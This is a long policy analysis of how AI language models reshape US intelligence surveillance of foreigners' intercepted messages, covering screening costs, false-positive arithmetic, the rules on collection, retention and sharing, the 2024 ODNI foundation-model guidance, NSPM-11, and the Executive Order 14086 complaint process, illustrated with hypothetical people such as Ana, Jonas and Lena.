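This cost estimate assumes that each message has 300 tokens, the word fragments by which companies price their models, that the instructions add 200, and that the model replies with 50, enough for a verdict and a one-line reason. At 10 million messages a day, the model takes in 5 billion tokens and produces 500 million. In 2025 Google charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. Late that year Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for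 Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. The price of a given level of ability has tended to fall, so the same work probably costs less in December 2026.

| Reader | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 analysts | $11.5 million | $4.2 billion |
| Cheap model | $700 | $260,000 |
| Strong model | $37,500 | $13.7 million |
| Strong model that reasons for 1,000 extra tokens per message | $287,500 | $105 million |

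Even the most expensive model costs about a fortieth as much as the analysts. An agency's costs would differ from these prices, because it would run the models on classified servers and pay extra to transcribe audio. But even at ten times the estimated cost, the models would be cheaper than the analysts.

People would still have to check the results. If the model flags one in a thousand of 10 million messages a day, analysts would have to read 10,000, which takes 20 people. If it flags one in a hundred, the agency needs 200. Checking would limit how much the agency can analyse, but people would read only about a hundredth of the messages or fewer.

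Investigating individuals thoroughly has also become affordable. Lermen and colleagues paid one to four dollars per person. At that price, an agency could run a similar search on each of Section 702's 349,823 targets for $350,000 to $1.4 million, and on ten million of the targets' correspondents, people in Jonas's position, for $10 million to $40 million.

### Screening 100 million people

AI models can read intercepted messages with little human labor, which makes it tempting to screen everyone. At that scale, small error rates matter. Suppose an agency screens 100 million people to find 1,000 real targets, using a tool that catches 99 percent of the targets and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. The tool would find 990 targets and wrongly flag about 100,000 other people.

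- Targets that the tool catches: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- Innocent people whom it flags: 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 99,999
- People flagged in total: about 101,000
- Share of them who are real targets: 990 / 100,989 ≈ 1 percent

The tool is excellent by ordinary standards, yet about 99 of every 100 people it flags are innocent, because even 0.1 percent of all innocent people is far more than the number of targets. For half the flags to be right, the tool would have to flag innocent people a hundred times less often.

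Human review helps only partly. If an analyst spends an hour on each flagged person, about 50 analysts can finish in a year. Suppose they confirm 95 percent of the real targets and clear 95 percent of the innocent. They would then confirm about 940 real targets and wrongly confirm about 5,000 others, so about five in six of the people left on the list would be innocent.

Reviewers may do worse than that, because people tend to trust machine output that is presented with confidence. The Decoder reports that one source told +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel often spent only about 20 seconds on each person flagged by Lavender, a system for scoring suspected militants, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denies using an automated kill list and says such systems only assist its analysts. According to Just Security, an analyst may also fear blame for ignoring a correct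 flag more than for acting on a false one.

If 95 million of the people screened are non-US persons abroad, a tool that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone will wrongly flag about 95,000 of them. But the tool is probably less accurate for some groups than others. If 20 million of these non-US persons speak languages for which it wrongly flags 0.5 percent of people, it will wrongly flag about 100,000 of those speakers, more than it wrongly flags among the other 80 million people screened.

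A wrongly flagged foreigner may only have an analyst read more of his mail, but he may also lose a visa, end up on a watchlist or attract his own government's attention, usually without learning why. The agency that sets the threshold for flagging people faces public anger and lost careers if it misses an attack. It faces almost no consequences for wrongly flagging a foreigner abroad, who can't vote in US elections and is unlikely to find out. That gives it a reason to accept more false flags abroad than it would at home.

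### The case that better models protect the innocent

A supporter of AI in intelligence could answer that AI should be compared with the tools agencies already use. If a keyword list wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people in the same population, it flags a million of them. A model that takes context into account and wrongly flags 0.1 percent would spare 900,000 people an analyst's attention, probably including the pharmacist ordering fentanyl.

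The Israeli military similarly told the Associated Press that AI makes intelligence more accurate and had often helped to minimize civilian casualties, but it did not publish data that would let anyone check this. The claim is plausible in principle, because people make mistakes too. A tired linguist may mishear a dialect, and an analyst with 500 messages to read in a day may judge one from half a sentence. A better translation model might have shown that a conversation about "payment" was about rent.

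The experiments also give this view some support. Lermen and colleagues could raise the confidence threshold until only 1 percent of matches were wrong and still find far more people than the older method did. Letting the model reason for longer raised the share of people it found at that error rate from 36.0 to 45.1 percent. An agency that wanted to avoid false matches could therefore set a high threshold and miss fewer people than it would have with older software. Missed threats are also errors, and the people they harm are often foreigners.

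The number of innocent people an agency examines depends on how many people it screens as well as on how accurate its tool is. The archive of Israel's Unit 8200 grew from the calls of tens of thousands of people to those of millions, roughly a hundredfold. If a new tool makes a tenth as many mistakes per person but is used on a hundred times as many people, it flags ten times as many innocent people. Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that they worried more about the number of arrests AI made possible in the West Bank than about its accuracy.

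A much larger share of the tool's flags would be correct if it were applied to a narrower group. Suppose ordinary intelligence work had first reduced the 100 million people to 100,000, including all 1,000 targets. The tool would then flag 990 targets and only 99 innocent people, so about 91 percent of its flags would be correct. This strongly supports using models on narrowly targeted collections but gives little support for using them on bulk data.

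Accuracy is also easier to measure for some questions than for others. To test whether a model correctly finds messages about a chemical shipment, an agency can have linguists read a sample. As Just Security points out, it can't do this for predictions about who may become dangerous. If a person whom the model flagged never attacks anyone, the model may have been wrong, or something may have stopped the attack. An agency could reasonably trust a measured error rate for finding Ana's invoices, but would have no comparable figure for a prediction that Jonas might one day help a trafficker.

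## Whether rules on searching, keeping and sharing bind a model

The rules on intercepted messages depend on when a state is considered to intrude on someone's privacy, which could be when the agency's equipment copies a message, when software searches it, or when a person reads it. The choice made little practical difference while software could only match words, because nobody learned much from a message until an analyst opened it. It matters much more once a model can read ten million messages and report one name without an analyst opening any of them.

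### When the intrusion happens

Most of the duties that the Pentagon, including the NSA, has toward the people concerned start when it has "collected" their information. Its 1982 rules treated electronic data as collected only after processing had made it intelligible. A manual issued in 2016 set an earlier point. As Feldman (2026) explains in *The Collection Fallacy*, information now generally counts as collected when an intelligence component receives it. It does not count if it only passes through a system, if someone views it without saving or using it, or if the component holds it for another agency and has no access to it for intelligence purposes.

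Under this definition, the Guaraní-speaking driver's phone call counts as collected when the NSA stores it, and a model that later reads the call collects nothing new. The exceptions leave it unclear whether a model collects every message when it reads the traffic on a cable as it goes by, saves one name and lets the rest go. The agency could argue that the other messages merely passed through, though the better answer is that it used every message to decide what to keep. Counting them all as collected would help the driver little, since the duties that follow collection mostly protect information about US persons.

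Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and the father of the law professor who addressed PCLOB in 2014, placed the intrusion much later in the process. In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (Posner, 2005), he argued that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not sentient and its sifting keeps most private data away from intelligence officers. The journalist Cathy Young (2006) quotes a later passage in which he accepted that FISA's limits would apply to an officer who wanted to scrutinize a conversation the program had picked out. In 2007 a federal appeals court made a similar point about computers that scan millions of emails for viruses or pornography, though the full court threw out that decision a year later for other reasons.

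Posner's position depends on a legal limit that applies when a person takes over from the machine. Americans have such a limit, but Jonas has very little protection at that point, because an analyst who wants to read his emails in Section 702 data only has to meet the general standard for searches.

The argument also depends on what the machine can do. City Journal's *Talking Sense on Spying* states the premise that a computer cannot eavesdrop because it does not "know" what anyone is saying. That was a fair description of keyword software. Whether or not a language model knows what Jonas wrote, it can summarize his message for an officer in English, with the important part first. A post by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, had already argued that a smarter reader, human or machine, learns more about us. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Surveillance by Algorithm*, also objected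 to the view that an intrusion occurs only when a person looks. He was writing after Snowden's documents showed that GCHQ had collected millions of webcam images from Yahoo users.

A third view comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the case about British bulk interception that the court later relied on in *Wieder*. The British government argued that the only meaningful interference came when it selected messages for examination. The court disagreed and divided bulk interception into four stages:

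1. The agency intercepts messages and first stores them.
2. It applies selectors or more complex searches to them, mostly automatically.
3. Analysts examine what the searches pick out.
4. The agency keeps the results, uses them and may share them.

The right to private life and correspondence applies at every stage, and the interference grows with each one. Intercepting messages and discarding some at once is not a particularly serious interference. The need for safeguards is highest at the end of the process, when the agency analyzes information about a particular person or an analyst examines the content. The word "or" suggests that analysis can be intrusive without a human reader. The court also repeated its earlier view that automatic processing increases the need for safeguards.

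Even so, the judges had older software in mind. A language model does the third stage's work of examination during the second stage, but the court's safeguards for examination apply to analysts. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticizes the judgment for treating access to stored data as a point on a scale of interference, when an earlier ruling in the same case had treated it as a separate and further interference. The change weakens protection at the moment of access, but a scale at least has room for a machine that reads more than a keyword filter and less than an analyst.

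Suppose the NSA holds ten million messages and a model reads them all to find out who supplies a laboratory. It reports only Jonas, and an analyst then reads three of his emails. Under the Pentagon's definition, nothing new happened after the messages arrived. In Posner's view, only Jonas lost some privacy. In the European court's view, there was an interference with everyone whose messages were in the data, which became more serious when the model searched them and was most serious for Jonas.

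If the model also keeps a short note on each person, an officer can ask it a week later which of them are ill and get a list without opening a single email. Posner could say that reading the list is itself human scrutiny. That seems right, but it changes his position considerably, because the intrusion then depends on what the system can tell people, whether or not anyone has read the messages. The European approach works better in this case. It also avoids an odd result of Posner's view, under which the only intrusion occurs when an analyst checks whether the model was right about Jonas, although that check may save Jonas from a false accusation. The British rules that the court examined required an analyst to view a communication before it could go into an intelligence report.

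### Searching

Just Security's July 2026 analysis of AI and foreign intelligence concerns Americans. The special limits on searching Section 702 data for Americans' information apply when an analyst types a name, address or other US-person term, which leaves a record that reviewers can check. A model that searches by meaning can return an American's messages without anyone typing such a term, so the limits remain in force but are not triggered.

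Those limits never protected Jonas, and FISA's definition of a query covers only communications of or concerning US persons. He relies on the general standard, which requires a search to have a foreign intelligence purpose and a specific factual basis, and not to return other material needlessly.

A model can meet the first two requirements with one question. An analyst who asks who supplies a known laboratory has a proper purpose and good grounds for expecting the data to contain an answer. Because the procedures apply to the question, the same grounds can justify reading every message in the database. The model may then find Ana, move on to Jonas and look through Jonas's other correspondents. If each of these steps counts as a new search, someone has to supply a factual basis each time, and the model can draft those too. Otherwise, the first justification covers every step.

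The third requirement can favour a search that involves reading far more messages. A keyword search for a chemical might return 5,000 messages, most of them irrelevant. A model that reads ten million messages and returns one name looks much better tailored, provided that "return" means what reaches the analyst. On that reading, the rule limits how much irrelevant material people see but not how much the model reads. That should satisfy anyone who agrees with Posner, but on the European court's view the rule limits the wrong thing.

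The purpose limits in Executive Order 14086 are a foreigner's main protection for data collected under Executive Order 12333. They apply to models more readily than rules about how the agency searches, because they depend on why it searches. If an analyst wants to know whether a Brazilian minister will resign, the order bars a search of unevaluated bulk data for that purpose, whether by a model or with XKEYSCORE. The limits are harder to apply to a model that runs all day with the instruction to flag anything of intelligence value. That instruction has no single purpose, so the limits work only if the agency ties each standing task to one of the six permitted purposes and records the instructions. For searches of data collected with selectors, the order has no such list of purposes, only general principles.

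### Keeping

Limits on retention protect people because most messages are still unread when the agency has to delete them. The agency can usually keep Americans' information for five years, but it can extend this period when a senior official signs a written finding that the material meets a foreign intelligence need. Just Security expects models to weaken this protection because they can draft justifications faster than staff can, and because analysts may mark more material as potentially valuable in the hope that a model will later find a connection in it.

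If a model proposes to keep 2 percent of ten million messages, the official who signs receives 200,000 justifications. Reading them at one minute each would take about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. The official would have to approve them in batches or check a sample, so the approval would give little assurance about any single message.

Executive Order 14086 sets the same retention period for foreigners' unreviewed data as for Americans'. This equal treatment is valuable, but it means that Ana's protection weakens whenever the rule for Americans does. She has less protection if the model has to decide whether a message contains foreign intelligence, because a model that applied Executive Order 12333's definition literally could keep nearly everything she writes.

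It is also unclear when an email counts as evaluated. The order's temporary limits apply to data that an agency has not yet evaluated. If a model's reading counts as evaluation, an agency could evaluate everything on the first day, and the limits would no longer apply to any of it. If only a person's decision counts, the time limit keeps running, but the agency may hold a summary of the email and the list of numbers that makes it searchable. The sensible reading is that both are personal information from the same interception and must be deleted with the email, but the order does not state this explicitly.

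Models could also shorten retention. An agency could have one review each week's intake and delete whatever has no apparent value. The five-year retention period is a maximum, so no rule prevents the agency from deleting messages years early. But a better model might find something useful in the same messages next year, which gives the agency a reason to keep them.

### Sharing

A reader who wants to know an American's masked name has to request it, which leaves a record. According to Just Security, a model that analyzes a set of reports can work out who the masked person is without a request. Masking never covered Ana, so she does not lose this protection.

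The limits on sharing in Executive Order 14086 assume a document and a recipient whom a trained official can vet. They still work when a model writes the report or answers a single question. If an FBI agent asks an NSA system whether Jonas has written to a chemical exporter, "yes" is information about Jonas, so the order's conditions should apply. The conditions become harder to apply when one agency gives another open-ended access to a model, because nobody can predict which facts it will reveal about which people.

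In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) directed the intelligence director, the Pentagon and others to start "joint AI data and model exchanges" within 120 days. If the NSA tuned a model on intercepted messages and put it on such an exchange, it would be unclear whether that counted as sharing the messages.

The intelligence agencies' own standards provide a safeguard that does not depend on nationality. They require analysts to document the source of each claim in a finished report and to separate what they know from what they infer. Just Security doubts that a language model can meet these standards, since its statements come from patterns in its training text and may change when someone asks again. A system that retrieves and cites particular messages does better, because the reader can open them. That would help Jonas if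 he were wrongly accused, but it would not protect his privacy.

### The 2024 guidance on foundation models

In November 2024 ODNI released interim guidance, written by government lawyers, on how surveillance rules apply to foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can do many tasks. The guidance covers each agency's guidelines under Executive Order 12333, which the Attorney General approves. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text (AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance Regarding the Acquisition and Use of Foundation AI Models* (2024)).

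| What the agency does | What the guidance requires | What that means for Ana's and Jonas's data |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a model | Buying it does not generally count as collecting the data it trained on; that depends mainly on whether the agency can and intends to get at the original data | No protection for people in the training data |
| Fine-tunes a model on intercepted messages, which changes the model's internal numbers ("weights") | Follow the Attorney General's guidelines where they cover the data; coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI before using FISA data | The coordination duty covers their data; the guidelines mostly protect Americans |
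| Connects a model to a database, leaving the weights alone | The same | The same |
| Puts a question to a model | Have an authorized purpose; an answer drawn only from data the agency already holds is generally not new collection | The purpose rule covers them; the advice on tracing and documenting results concerns US persons |

As the last row shows, the NSA collects nothing new when it uses a model to answer questions from emails it already has, however much it learns. This answers the Pentagon's question about collection for the most common case.

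The guidance never mentions non-US persons or Executive Order 14086. Its main protections apply to "covered information", meaning whatever an agency's own guidelines cover, "including U.S. person information". Executive Order 12333 requires agencies to have those guidelines for information about US persons, so Ana's email will often fall outside them unless it mentions an American. The lawyers also promised to review the guidance's effect on US persons' privacy every six months, but made no similar promise for anyone else.

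Parts of the guidance protect foreigners, perhaps by accident. Before the NSA fine-tunes a model on Section 702 data, it must coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI, regardless of who wrote the data. The guidance also does not authorize agencies to share models trained on intercepted information, and any proposal to do so needs separate approval. Nor does it displace other law, so Executive Order 14086 still applies. It is uncertain whether training a model on a foreigner's emails complies with that order. An agency might classify the training as testing or a similar technical task, for which staff may use unreviewed data.

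### Whether a model contains what it learned

Feldman, then a law student at Yale, thinks the guidance goes wrong when it applies these rules to fine-tuned models. The rules suppose that information comes in separate records that an agency can tag, search and delete. Training leaves no stored copy of the documents, only a changed set of weights that shapes later answers. He takes the Pentagon's rules one by one:

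- **Retention.** If the agency has to delete one document that it used in training, it may have to discard the entire model, because no reliable method removes one document's influence short of retraining.
- **Sharing.** Anyone who used the model would need permission to see the whole training set, perhaps millions of documents, and nobody can share "less" of a model.
- **Searching.** A search presupposes stored records, whereas a prompt makes the model generate text.

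He concludes that cautious agencies will avoid training their own models and buy commercial ones that they cannot inspect. In the short term, he would exempt models that pass privacy tests. In the longer term, he would rewrite the guidelines to distinguish storing a document from learning from it, so that the rules apply to what the user sees.

One objection is that models sometimes memorize passages from their training data and can repeat them, especially passages that occur often or contain unusual sequences. Personal details are often unusual, so a model might reproduce a rare surname next to a phone number. Feldman acknowledges the risk but thinks agencies can manage it by adding noise during training, filtering the model's output, testing it for leaks before use and logging its answers. He cites one technique that reduced leaks of personal information to zero in its authors' tests while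 keeping more than 99 percent of the model's usefulness. He concedes that none of these methods is perfect.

His remedy would do much less for foreigners than for Americans. An agency can filter Americans' names out of a model's answers and still have a useful intelligence tool, but filtering out foreigners' names would defeat the tool's purpose, which is to find out about foreigners. An exemption aimed at Americans' information would therefore let a model learn from Ana's emails, free it from deletion rules and still allow it to name her.

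The old rules are also more workable than he suggests. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive to the intelligence agencies, already requires them to decide whether each model has "the reasonable potential to reveal or recreate classified data". If a model does, its answers normally take the highest classification of any data it has been exposed to. Agencies could apply the same test to Ana's emails and treat a model that can reproduce them as still holding them. They could also give a fine-tuned model the same deletion date as the oldest message in its training set, then fine-tune a fresh copy on data they may still keep. That would cost money, but far less than training a model from scratch.

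Feldman's argument also does not apply to the most likely arrangement, in which an agency connects a model to a database. The messages then stay in the database as separate records, and he agrees that the older rules fit more easily. An agency that wants to know what Ana wrote last week has little reason to train a model on her emails when it can have a model read them.

### The framework that Trump replaced

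President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI (NSM-25) and an accompanying risk management framework on 24 October 2024. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the US privacy group EPIC, describes the framework as prohibiting some uses of AI, listing high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny and setting minimum practices for managing risk. Several of its rules protected people regardless of nationality. The framework barred agencies from letting AI make the final decision on a person's entry to the United States, which would have mattered to Jonas on his way to Florida. It also treated the use of AI to classify someone as a suspected terrorist as high-impact where that could affect their freedom or immigration status.

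Agencies could waive the framework's minimum practices, and Just Security points out that it did not deal with how models undermine the rules on retention, masking and searching.

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". NSPM-11 tells agencies to adopt AI faster and forbids them to use it for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". It also requires them to follow laws protecting the privacy of "American citizens" when they use AI. EPIC objects that US persons include many noncitizens. The surveillance ban does not protect Ana, because reading her email is lawful and an analyst has authorized it.

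Another clause affects the limits that AI companies sought earlier in the year. It requires agencies to make sure that no company can block, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. If a supplier had built its model to refuse to profile foreigners by religion, an agency could argue that the refusal broke this rule. Militaries understandably don't want suppliers to switch off their tools in wartime, but the clause makes company safeguards a less promising substitute for law.

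Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum more favorably. He sees it and an executive order on AI security issued a few days earlier as a turn to a more cautious stance, after the administration had given technology firms a fairly free hand. The memorandum does require agencies to test AI systems for reliability, and a well-tested model should make fewer mistakes about Jonas. But its precautions concern whether the systems work and who controls them, not the privacy of the people whose messages they read.

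The replacement rules could still matter more than the memorandum. The memorandum ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems, with a classified annex, within 90 days, by early September. It told the drafters to follow the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. No governance policy had appeared publicly by early December 2026. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October the White House put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of its AI policy and gave him 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Clayton will therefore lead the work on the risks of these tools while also being responsible for coordinating the agencies that want to use them.

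For now, the status of the older directives is unclear. The interim guidance cites the rescinded framework throughout, and the intelligence community's web page on *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* lists the two together. The guidance could therefore count as "associated guidance", although it mainly interprets older surveillance rules that remain in force. ODNI's directive borrowed its minimum practices from the rescinded framework but also rests on a statute, which a memorandum cannot repeal. The statute's text, in Congress.wiki's *50 USC 3334m*, requires standards for documenting training data and guidance on acquiring already trained models. Such records could at least let an overseer find out whether a model had trained on Ana's mail.

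Executive Order 14086 is still in force, and NSPM-11 does not mention it. The order is now the main set of limits on what a model may do with foreigners' intercepted data.

### The case that models enforce the rules better

Defenders of these tools can accept much of this and still argue that a model protects people better than human analysts do. Their first argument, which comes from Posner, is that fewer officials read strangers' private messages if a model does the sifting. A model can also narrow a search in ways a keyword cannot, for instance by leaving out medical messages before an analyst sees the results.

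Record-keeping may be the strongest part of the protection when a model does the analysis. In the British system that the European court examined, an analyst who added a selector chose a reason from a drop-down menu and typed an explanation. The quality of these statements impressed an independent commissioner, but people can check only a sample. Software can log every question put to a model, every message it opened and every answer it gave. A second model could then compare each reason with the case file and flag searches that look improper, such as an analyst looking up a former partner. ODNI's directive already requires agencies to audit their AI systems and, as far as practicable, to keep records that trace answers back to the data.

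A complete log could improve protection for foreigners. Counting the searches on people like Jonas would take almost no work, and reviewers could examine searches on foreigners as closely as those on Americans, which human reviewers have never made a priority.

A log can show which messages the model opened and what it concluded, but it can't reliably show why the model picked Jonas, because no one can yet look inside a model and check its reasoning. An agent that runs hundreds of searches for each question would also produce far more records than people could read, so the auditors would depend on another model. If the two models share a weakness, the second may miss the first one's mistakes.

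Four kinds of evidence would support the defenders:

- **Counts of reading.** An agency could report how many foreigners' messages its staff opened before and after it introduced a model, and how many the model summarized and kept. If the first number fell tenfold while the second rose a thousandfold, Posner would see a gain and the European court would probably see a greater interference.
- **Planted violations.** Overseers could hide 500 improper searches among genuine ones and measure how many the auditing model catches, how many proper searches it wrongly flags, and how human reviewers do on the same set. A test of that size could easily distinguish a 90 percent catch rate from an 80 percent one.
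- **Deletion tests.** Testers could take messages that the agency deleted on schedule and try to recover their contents from its models, summaries and search indexes.
- **Results by group.** Each figure should cover foreigners separately and include the less common languages, where models are likeliest to make mistakes.

No US agency has published results of this kind for intercepted data. Secrecy is part of the reason, since a detailed account of what a model flags could help people avoid detection. But secrecy does not explain why the agencies have not published totals, since ODNI already publishes a yearly count of US-person search terms without revealing whom the agencies were looking for.

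## How a foreigner can complain

Outsiders cannot check how an agency's model has treated a particular person's messages, so a foreigner who suspects a mistake needs someone with a security clearance to do it. Executive Order 14086 provides such a check for people in some countries. The Civil Liberties Protection Officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates the complaint, and the Data Protection Review Court, a panel within the Justice Department, can then review the officer's decision.

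Suppose Lena, a Serbian citizen who has lived in Vienna for ten years, buys supplies for a university laboratory. She has used an account with a US provider to email Ana about an order. In 2026 an American consulate refuses her a tourist visa and gives no reason that makes sense to her. She suspects that an agency read her emails and misunderstood them.

### From Vienna to Washington

According to ODNI's *Signals Intelligence Redress Mechanism*, Lena must send her complaint to the officer through a public authority in a qualifying state, which for her is Austria's data protection authority. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which includes the EU's national authorities, provides a template form, and its secretariat forwards complaints to Washington.

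Under the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14086* (2022), a complainant must explain why she thinks an agency broke the rules, what she wants done, how her data reached the United States, which agencies were involved if she knows, and what else she has tried. She does not have to show that anyone intercepted her messages, which almost nobody could do.

The Austrian authority confirms the complainant's identity and checks that she is acting for herself and that the complaint is not frivolous. Organizations cannot complain, so Reporters Without Borders, which helped to win the German case against the BND, would have to find individual journalists willing to complain in their own names.

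The officer then investigates. Agencies must give the officer the necessary information, but only in ways "consistent with the protection of intelligence sources and methods". The officer decides whether there was a "covered violation", meaning that an agency harmed Lena's privacy or civil liberties by breaking the Constitution, FISA, Executive Order 12333, the 2022 order or the procedures made under them. The officer must apply the law impartially but also defer, where appropriate, to the judgments of national security officials. Some of those judgments may rest on the officer's own assessment of the government's intelligence priorities.

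When the review ends, the Austrian authority tells Lena that it "either did not identify any covered violations" or that the officer "issued a determination requiring appropriate remediation". The order sets this wording and forbids the officer to confirm or deny that she was under surveillance. Lena receives the same sentence whether no agency ever held any of her messages, the NSA lawfully read them all, or the officer has just ordered the NSA to delete them.

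The officer has good reason to be secretive, since a foreign spy who got real answers could complain about several accounts and learn which ones the NSA was watching. That reason weakens with time, and the order allows for this a little. At least every five years, starting by October 2027, the Commerce Department must ask the agencies whether they have declassified anything about a complaint, and must tell the complainant if they have.

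### Before the review court

Lena has 60 days to apply to the DPRC, according to the Justice Department's *DPRC Resources*. She applies through the Austrian authority, pays no fee and may use a lawyer, but she has to challenge the decision without knowing what it was.

The Justice Department's privacy office picks three judges in rotation, and the presiding judge chooses a special advocate. The advocate is a lawyer with a security clearance who argues for Lena's interests but does not represent her as a client. The advocate can read the classified record, which Lena and her own lawyer will never see, and may send Lena written questions, but only after the Justice Department has checked with the agencies that the questions reveal nothing secret. If the judges hold a hearing, the advocate and the agency's lawyers argue the law, and Lena takes no part.

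Under the Data Protection Review Court's *Rules of Procedure* (2025), only the civil liberties officer can add facts to the record, though the advocate may suggest that the judges ask the officer for more. The officer's first search may miss something, for example if Lena has two email accounts and the officer looked for only one. If the judges then find no evidence in the record that signals intelligence involved her information, they must issue a decision saying so.

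If there is such evidence, the judges ask whether the officer's finding was legally correct and supported by "substantial evidence". In American courts this is a fairly lenient test, which a finding passes if a reasonable person could have reached it from the evidence in the record. The regulation that created the panel, the Federal Register's *Data Protection Review Court* (2022), also requires the judges to interpret the order exclusively under US law. Lena's advocate therefore could not rely on the European Court of Human Rights' view that interference grows at each stage of bulk interception.

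If the judges disagree with the officer, they replace the officer's decision with their own, and the agencies must obey it. The judges' decision is binding only in Lena's case, although later panels may consult it. Lena again hears only that either the review found no violation or the court ordered a remedy.

An intelligence agency can also ask the DPRC to review the officer's decision, and Lena would never find out. The agency would have little reason to appeal unless the officer had found a violation, so telling her about the appeal would reveal that she had been under surveillance. A special advocate would still argue for her, but could not ask her anything.

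### Who appoints the judges

The Attorney General appoints at least six judges for renewable four-year terms, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce, the Director of National Intelligence and PCLOB. Candidates must not have worked for the executive branch in the previous two years, and the Attorney General must try to ensure that at least half of the judges have judicial experience. The Attorney General may not interfere in a case, and may remove a judge only for misconduct, malfeasance, breach of security, neglect of duty or incapacity. Similarly, the Director of National Intelligence may not interfere with the civil liberties officer's reviews, and may remove the officer because of them only on the same grounds.

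These rules give the judges more independence than most government lawyers have. But the Attorney General who appoints them also helps to certify Section 702 surveillance each year and approves the agencies' procedures under Executive Order 12333. The first judges took office in November 2023, so their terms end in late 2027, and an Attorney General can decline to reappoint them without any misconduct on their part. It is uncertain how far the rules bind a President who wants to remove a judge. Duball reports that Latombe's pending appeal disputes the court's independence.

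### What they can order

If an agency broke the rules, the officer or the judges can order it to:

- stop collecting Lena's data where it has no authority to do so;
- delete data that it acquired unlawfully, or the results of an improper search;
- restrict access to lawfully collected data to trained staff;
- recall intelligence reports that contain unlawfully acquired or improperly shared data;
- correct procedural errors.

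The order lists these as examples. It does not mention compensation, an apology or a new decision on Lena's visa. If the NSA recalled a mistaken report, her next application might succeed, though she would not learn why.

Any remedy must address only Lena's complaint and disturb intelligence work as little as possible. The judges must ask the affected agency for its views before they choose a remedy. If the same fault affected ten thousand other people, the decision would not require the agency to delete those people's data.

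A single complaint can still have wider effects. The officer and the judges must report violations of Section 702 rules to the Justice Department, which must inform the FISC, and that court can demand a general correction. Agencies must also act to prevent serious failures from recurring. But no court receives such a report about collection under Executive Order 12333.

### Who cannot complain

Only people in qualifying states can use the process. The Attorney General designates a state after finding that its laws appropriately protect Americans' data when it conducts signals intelligence, that it allows or is likely to allow commercial transfers of personal data to the United States, and that the designation serves American interests. The EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway have qualified since 10 July 2023, the United Kingdom since 12 October 2023 and Switzerland since 15 September 2024.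 The Attorney General can withdraw a designation with immediate effect.

The order also limits which data a complaint can concern, so living in Vienna is not enough to qualify. A covered violation must involve "data transferred to the United States from a qualifying state" after that state's designation took effect.

| Message | Can its writer complain? |
|---|---|
| Lena's 2026 email to Ana, stored by a US provider | Yes |
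| The same email, which the NSA copies from an Atlantic cable on its way to that provider | Probably, because the data was on its way from Austria to the United States |
| Lena's email from an Austrian account to a friend in Cairo, which the NSA copies from a Mediterranean cable | Almost certainly not, because nobody was sending it to the United States |
| Lena's email of 2022, stored by a US provider, which a model reads in 2026 | No, because the transfer came before July 2023 |
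| Ana's email from São Paulo, stored by a US provider | No, because Brazil does not qualify |

In the Cairo case, a lawyer could argue that the NSA transferred the message to the United States when it sent home a copy. But the rest of the order suggests that the process protects only people whose data is transferred commercially. A complainant has to explain how the data reached the United States, and a state can qualify only if it allows commercial transfers or is likely to. The order's limits on collection, retention and sharing still apply to Lena's email to Cairo, but she cannot complain if an agency breaks them. Much of the overseas interception that no judge reviews is therefore outside the complaint process too.

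The cutoff date matters more now that models can easily read old messages. If an agency may keep Lena's 2022 email for five years, a model could go on analyzing it until 2027, and no breach of the rules during that time would be a covered violation.

If Jonas emails someone about Ana from Berlin through a US provider, she might argue that she can complain, because the email sent information about her from a qualifying state to the United States and the order's definition of a complaint does not mention where the complainant lives. But the DPRC's rules send an applicant to the authority in "the complainant's qualifying state", and Ana has none. She would first have to persuade a German authority to forward her complaint, and it would have little reason to agree.

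### One complaint in more than two years

About 530 million people live in qualifying states. On 13 November 2025, 28 months after the process opened, PCLOB (2025) reported that the civil liberties officer had received one qualifying complaint and was still deciding it. The order encourages PCLOB to certify every year that the process is working as the order requires, but PCLOB could not do so because it had no completed case to review.

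In *International Cooperation for Data Governance*, a speech in Venice on 21 April, Williams (2026) said that PCLOB's staff were reviewing how the process had worked for the first complaint and expected to publish a report later that year. Her wording suggests that the officer had finished handling that complaint. PCLOB's list of announcements in late November 2026 included a new report on the FBI but none on the complaints process. There is no public sign that the DPRC has decided a case, but its decisions are classified.

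The small number of complaints is weak evidence that few people have been harmed, because the harm is secret. Many Europeans have probably never heard of the complaints process, and those who have may see little point in waiting for a one-sentence reply that tells them nothing. The official count also leaves out complaints that national authorities rejected, so it does not show how many people tried to complain.

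The low number is still a problem, because one case cannot show whether the officer finds violations when they exist, how often the judges overrule the officer, or whether agencies obey.

### Ordinary courts and the Privacy Act

Lena could sue in an American court instead, but she would first have to show that the surveillance had harmed her or was about to. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups in the United States challenged Section 702. They often spoke to foreigners who were likely targets, and some had started flying abroad to meet people rather than risk a phone call. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that they had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, because the harm they feared was not "certainly impending".

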